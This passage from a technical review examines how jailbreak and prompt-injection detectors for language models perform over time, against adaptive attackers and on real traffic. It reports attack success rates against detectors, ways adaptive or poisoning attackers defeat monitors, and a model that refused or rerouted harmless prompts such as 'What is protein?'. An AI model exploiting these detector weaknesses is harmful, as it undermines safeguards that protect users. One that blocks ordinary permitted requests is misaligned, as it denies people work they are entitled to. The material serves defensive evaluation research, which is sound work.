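This could have reinforced the detector's mistakes, but the attacks changed slowly enough to prevent it. Each version could recognise most of the next week's attacks, and training on them prepared it for the week after. The method worked less well when the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month. The self-labelled detector's TPR was then 97.3% at an FPR of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% with correct labels. With one week of human labels and monthly retraining, its TPR was 95.6%, almost the same as without retraining.

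The change may be slow partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks combine one of 76 templates from a public website with a harmful request. The researchers simulated each day's attacks by drawing templates according to their popularity on the site. Once a template has appeared, its later uses are new wordings of a known attack, which are much easier to catch than a new kind of attack.

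Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught only 10% from one attack and 14% from the other. Retraining had kept the detector up to date with gradual changes in attacks but had not prepared it for attacks of a very different form.

A second proposed method, active monitoring, is meant for such attacks and looks at what a prompt does rather than how it is written. If a prompt draws a harmful answer, a language model separates the request from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, into the same surrounding text and sends them to a small chat model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

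| Attacks that drew harmful answers | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| First automated attack | 10% | 51% |
| Second automated attack | 14% | 79% |

Active monitoring acts only after the target model has answered, and each check requires further calls to a model. On the main dataset, at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts, while the retrained detector caught 99.8%. Active monitoring may be most useful for finding new attacks that analysts can add to the detector's training data.

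### Six rounds of updates in a commercial service

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports a more recent test over time, using threats that got past Sangfor's detector between April and June 2026. In each of six rounds, the system generated examples of one new threat and trained a new version of the 1.7-billion-parameter detector. Three of the threats were new disguises for familiar kinds of harm. The other three were plainly worded prompts on subjects the detector had not learned to flag.

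The test prompts came mostly from real traffic and were separate from the examples that started each round. The table gives F1 scores on the test set for each threat:

| Round and threat | Before any update | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New disguise | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| 2. Misinformation about territory | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
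| 3. Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 4. Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| 5. New disguise | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| 6. New disguise | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The detector learned each threat quickly and retained what it learned. Each round starts again from the same base model and trains on the data kept from every round so far, which protects against forgetting. The average F1 on six general safety benchmarks also held steady, at 85.3% before the updates and 86.8% after.

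But training on one threat did little to improve detection of the next. For the last five threats, all the earlier rounds together raised F1 by an average of 6.7 points, while the round of training on the threat itself raised it by 36.3. Sangfor chose threats that had got past the detector, so low starting scores are to be expected, but this does not explain why the scores stayed low through several rounds of training on other threats.

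The updates corrected different kinds of error. The paper gives separate rates for two threats, comparing the original detector with the version trained on each threat:

| Threat | TPR before | TPR after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| New disguise, round 5 | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original detector already caught almost every attack that used the disguise, but it also flagged two thirds of the harmless prompts that used it. The update removed nearly all of these false alarms without lowering the TPR, so it did more than move the threshold. The training data included harmless requests in that disguise, which probably account for much of the gain, although Sangfor did not test a detector trained without them.

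When Sangfor kept only the training examples that the current detector got wrong or was unsure about, F1 on gambling was 90.1%. Adding a sample of easier examples raised F1 to 98.6%, with a higher TPR and a lower FPR. This is relevant to self-play, where the attacker looks for the detector's mistakes. Those mistakes are useful training examples, but training only on them can make the detector unbalanced.

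Each round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats over the period. It failed twice on the remaining threat because the language models that generate its training data could not produce good enough examples, so Sangfor's security staff took over.

The 16 to 24 hours do not include the time it takes somebody to notice the threat and collect enough examples, during which attacks can succeed repeatedly. Peng and colleagues similarly consider their own method better suited to harms that build up over many conversations than to cases where a single answer could do great damage.

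New threats can be hard to notice. The paper compares Sangfor's system with AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when prompts look unusual. The two kinds of misinformation looked ordinary, so AdaptiveGuard never updated for either, and its F1 on misinformation about territory was 18.8%.

### Attacks that adapt to the detector

An adaptive attacker tries a prompt, sees whether the detector blocks it, and uses the result to choose the next attempt. Published defences have generally done much worse against adaptive attacks than in their original tests, and Fomin cites research in which such attacks got past twelve of them.

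Qi and colleagues provide a partial comparison for a detector trained by self-play. With 50 strategies in the pool, the detector missed 54% of the fixed attacks from excluded families. The later, adaptive attacker with 150 strategies got past that version of the detector on 84% of requests, even though the attacker's strategies did not come from those families.

The two percentages measure different things. The first is the share of prompts, while the second is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 60 attempts succeeded. The harmful requests also differed, and the 84% partly reflects the attacker's larger pool of strategies, which included mutated, combined and newly collected ones as well as older ones. Still, a persistent attacker using variants of known strategies can be more likely to get past a detector than a single attempt with an unfamiliar strategy.

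Training a model against an attacker that learns doesn't guarantee protection from a different attacker. Qi and colleagues tested their attacker on three chat models trained this way with *MAGIC*, and it obtained harmful answers to between 97% and 100% of requests, with up to 60 queries per request. The attacks used in training were evidently not varied enough to prepare the models for this attacker.

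The tests on excluded families, excluded datasets and later attacks all used fixed prompts, so their miss rates apply only to attackers who do not adapt to the detector. If a detector misses 26% of a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks, we should expect an attacker who can keep revising them to succeed on more than 26% of requests. Fixed tests are still useful for comparing versions of a detector, but the version that does best on them is not necessarily the hardest to attack.

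Frequent updates may make it harder for attackers to adapt, because an attack that worked last week may no longer work. But Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a detector updates itself could design attacks to exploit that process. For instance, an attacker might send misleading examples in the hope that they enter the training data. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before training begins, partly to make such poisoning harder.

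## Do low false positive rates on test sets hold on real traffic?

A published FPR applies to the benign prompts that the testers used. A service that adopts the same detector with the same threshold may see a much higher rate, or a lower one, because its users send different prompts. The overall FPR is an average over kinds of prompt:

overall FPR = sum over kinds of (share of benign prompts × FPR for that kind).

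These invented figures show how much the mixture can matter:

| Harmless prompts | Share of traffic | FPR | Contribution to overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions in English | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Long documents | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Prompts in other languages | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Elaborate role-plays | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

Developers who tested only short English questions would measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate on real traffic would be about 0.5%. Role-plays make up 1% of that traffic but cause about two fifths of the false alarms.

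Decoys can cause the opposite error, making the FPR higher on the test set than on real traffic. They make up 45% of Qi and colleagues' training examples, a far larger share than most services are likely to receive. With the threshold in the table, a test set made half of role-plays and half of short questions would give an FPR of about 10%. Developers with a limit of 1% would then raise the threshold and miss more attacks, even though the detector already met the limit on real traffic.

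Real traffic is hard to imitate. When Anthropic deployed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic test data, though Anthropic judged that the classifier still worked well. The mix of traffic can also change after deployment. This happened to Sangfor's detector when prompts began using a new disguise, and the detector flagged two thirds of the harmless prompts that used it.

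### Calibrating to a false positive budget

A false positive budget is the maximum FPR a developer allows when setting the threshold. With a budget of 5% and 200 benign prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. A different sample would have a different top ten, so the threshold depends partly on chance. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that, with a sample of this size, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9% on new prompts from the same source. With a budget of 1%, the threshold would depend on only the two highest scores.

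They tested whether such thresholds carry over from curated prompts to real ones. The curated prompts came from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and the real ones from ToxicChat and WildChat. They ran four detectors that use a chat model's internals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and benign examples.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
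- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe works like the ones that Fomin tested.

The evaluation also included a simple baseline that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Pairing the detectors with four small open chat models gave 20 combinations.

Thresholds calibrated on Dolly to a 5% false positive rate (FPR) worked poorly on ToxicChat and WildChat. On each dataset, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. MTK's FPR on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Chance could explain rates up to 9%, but most of the rates on ToxicChat were higher.

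Recalibrating on real prompts brought the FPR back near 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. For the linear probe, averaged over twelve attack families:

| Chat model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
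| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe on Llama 2 has a false positive rate of about 5% on Dolly and detects about 95% of the attacks. With a threshold that meets the false positive budget on ToxicChat, it detects about 70% of them.

Some of the mismatch arises because MTK and the probe also use Dolly prompts as benign examples, so they give other Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which lowers the threshold. This cannot explain the failures of the simple baseline, which uses no examples. Small calibration samples do not explain the gap either, because MTK's FPR was lower with equally small samples from ToxicChat. Thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat likewise worked better on ToxicChat, though neither match was exact.

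WildChat's labels are automatic, so some of the apparent false alarms may be harmful prompts. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

### What a strict budget does to the true positive rate

With thresholds calibrated on real prompts to allow a 1% false positive rate, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with any chat model. MTK on Llama 3 caught 17.4%, even though its average AUROC was 0.962.

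The averages also hide near-total failures on single attack families. On SAA, which adds a suffix to the request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama 2 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at the 5% budget. Most of the attacks scored just below the threshold. When the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100%, so a small calibration error could determine whether the detector caught nearly all of these attacks or few of them.

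Tehabsim and colleagues then changed MTK's stored examples. MTK keeps 800 harmful and 800 benign prompts. At each layer of the chat model, it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and computes

average rank of the k nearest benign examples = (k + 1) / 2 + (m₁ + … + m_k) / k,

where m_j is the number of harmful examples closer than the j-th nearest benign one. If the three nearest benign examples are first, third and fourth in the list, the m values are 0, 1 and 1, and the average rank is 2.67. MTK flags a prompt whose ranks across the layers form an unusual pattern for a benign prompt. Changing the stored examples can therefore change the score of a prompt that has not itself changed.

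The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts in the style of SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and recalibrated to 5%:

| Chat model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other families caught, before | Other families caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
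| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples closed the gap but somewhat lowered detection of the other eleven families. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful prompts had almost no effect on these two models, so the SAA style was responsible. On Llama 2, ordinary replacements lowered detection of the other families as much as the SAA examples did. On Mistral, the SAA examples made detection worse throughout.

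This experiment changed only the harmful examples. Another redrew both the harmful and benign examples while keeping the test prompts the same. Detection of SAA on Mistral then ranged from 0% to 100%, but because both kinds of examples changed, their effects cannot be separated.

Nobody appears to have run the same tests on a detector trained by self-play. Such a detector stores what it learns in its weights and may learn a new attack without losing an old one. But each round of training changes its scores, so a threshold from an earlier round may no longer keep the false positive rate within the limit. Developers who recalibrate after a round should also recheck the true positive rate for each known attack family.

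### Anthropic's classifiers on production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment to measure how often their classifiers would refuse real requests. The classifiers ran on Anthropic's traffic but could not block anything.

The final design has two stages. A linear probe reads the target model's activations as the model writes and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores. This design uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone.

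The probe scores the answer repeatedly as the target model writes it, and a single flag can stop the answer, so the probe needs protection against brief false alarms. Training therefore averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weights each position in the text in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position with an averaged score of 4 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of 0, so training heavily penalizes high scores in harmless conversations.

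The final system flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. But their own version of that older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, and the exchange classifier flagged 0.038%. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore seems to come from something other than the final design, perhaps different training data, thresholds or traffic.

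The developers had calibrated both of those earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and production traffic set off fewer flags than WildChat did. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on Dolly and found that production traffic set off more flags than the calibration prompts. Calibration can therefore overestimate or underestimate the flag rate in production, depending on which prompts the developer uses.

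Some users, such as chemistry teachers, could also have harmless requests flagged much more often than an average of 0.05% suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the probe and a fine-tuned classifier to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

Some examples come from public use of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards also cover hacking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" made the service switch to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal response. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark, it switched on every prompt. Benchmark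 prompts are not typical traffic, but these results show that interventions can be highly concentrated in particular sets of prompts.

The low flag rate would mean little if the classifiers missed most attacks. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. No attack got it to answer all eight. That is 0.005 discoveries per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems tested, compared with 0.019 for the older design. But the rate is based on a single discovery, and if attempts were independent, its 95% interval would run from almost zero to 0.028, which includes the older design's rate.

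Paid testers of an earlier two-stage version also found no attack that got all the questions answered, but experts outside that programme later found some with automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic has since reported that an automated system matched or beat the best human submissions against three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers.

### When the yardstick is another classifier

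Real traffic has no labels, so a company cannot directly compute a detector's TPR on it. It can instead compare the detector with one that uses more compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

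At an FPR of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it is not a TPR in the usual sense.

Suppose 100 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them plus 20 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of the 100 conversations that the stronger classifier flagged, so between 58 and 78 of those flags are correct. It may also catch anywhere from none to all of the 20 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, so its true TPR could be anything from 58% to 98%. If the stronger classifier also decides what counts as a false alarm, any harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches raises the measured FPR. This may matter in practice, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment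 found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

An FPR of 1% is 20 times the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged, but the two systems are used differently. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (2026) notes that self-assessment does not block requests. A false alarm takes some reviewing time but does not interrupt the user, and the priority scores help reviewers decide where to start.

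### A detector that flagged harmless text more often than attacks

A detector can become useless when the kind of text changes. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on the text that AI agents receive from tools such as email and customer databases. ProtectAI's detector flagged 13.6% of 110 harmless tool responses and only 9.8% of 133 attacks. The samples are too small to show that it did worse than guessing, but there is no sign that it could tell attacks from harmless responses at the threshold tested.

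The harmless responses were realistic but came from simulated runs, so this was not a test on live traffic. Dingeto and Leeney left every detector at a threshold of 0.5 rather than calibrating them all to the same false positive rate.

Their own detector, which they trained on tool responses, caught 99.2% of the same attacks and flagged none of the 110 harmless texts. It had not been trained on the four tools in this test, but the same language models wrote the training and test attacks. When two other models wrote the attacks, it caught 85.5% and 90.0% of them. The comparison is better evidence that training on the right kind of text helps than of which detector would do best in another company's service.

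### What to measure before relying on a published rate

A detector that raises no false alarms on 110 texts may still have a substantial FPR. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence, known as the rule of three. For 110 texts the limit is 2.7%, as Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge. For 1,000 prompts it is about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. Showing that the FPR is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

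When there are some false alarms, the interval around a small rate can still be wide:

| False alarms | Benign prompts | Measured FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.016% to 0.12% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.037% to 0.066% |

The usual test sets are much smaller than this. Qi and colleagues' self-play detector passed 97.6% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and flagged the other 6. The confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.9% to 5.2%, and that doesn't account for the difference between XSTest and real traffic. These intervals also assume independent prompts. If one customer sends the same template a thousand times, the deployer learns about only one kind of prompt.

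A deployer can run the detector in the background on a random sample of its own traffic, choose a threshold, and check it on a later sample. Reviewers need to read only the flagged prompts to count the false alarms, which is manageable when flags are rare. If nobody can read them, the FPR is still at most the flag rate divided by (1 − r), where r is the share of prompts that are attacks.

The budget should still be set on the FPR rather than the flag rate. If 0.5% of prompts were attacks and the deployer allowed the detector to flag only 0.1% of all traffic, even a perfect detector would miss at least 80% of the attacks.

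To measure how many attacks the detector misses, the deployer needs to score labelled attacks from several families at the threshold chosen on real traffic, because missed attacks don't appear among the flags. It should also measure the false positive rate separately for the languages and subjects that matter to its users, with a large enough sample for each.
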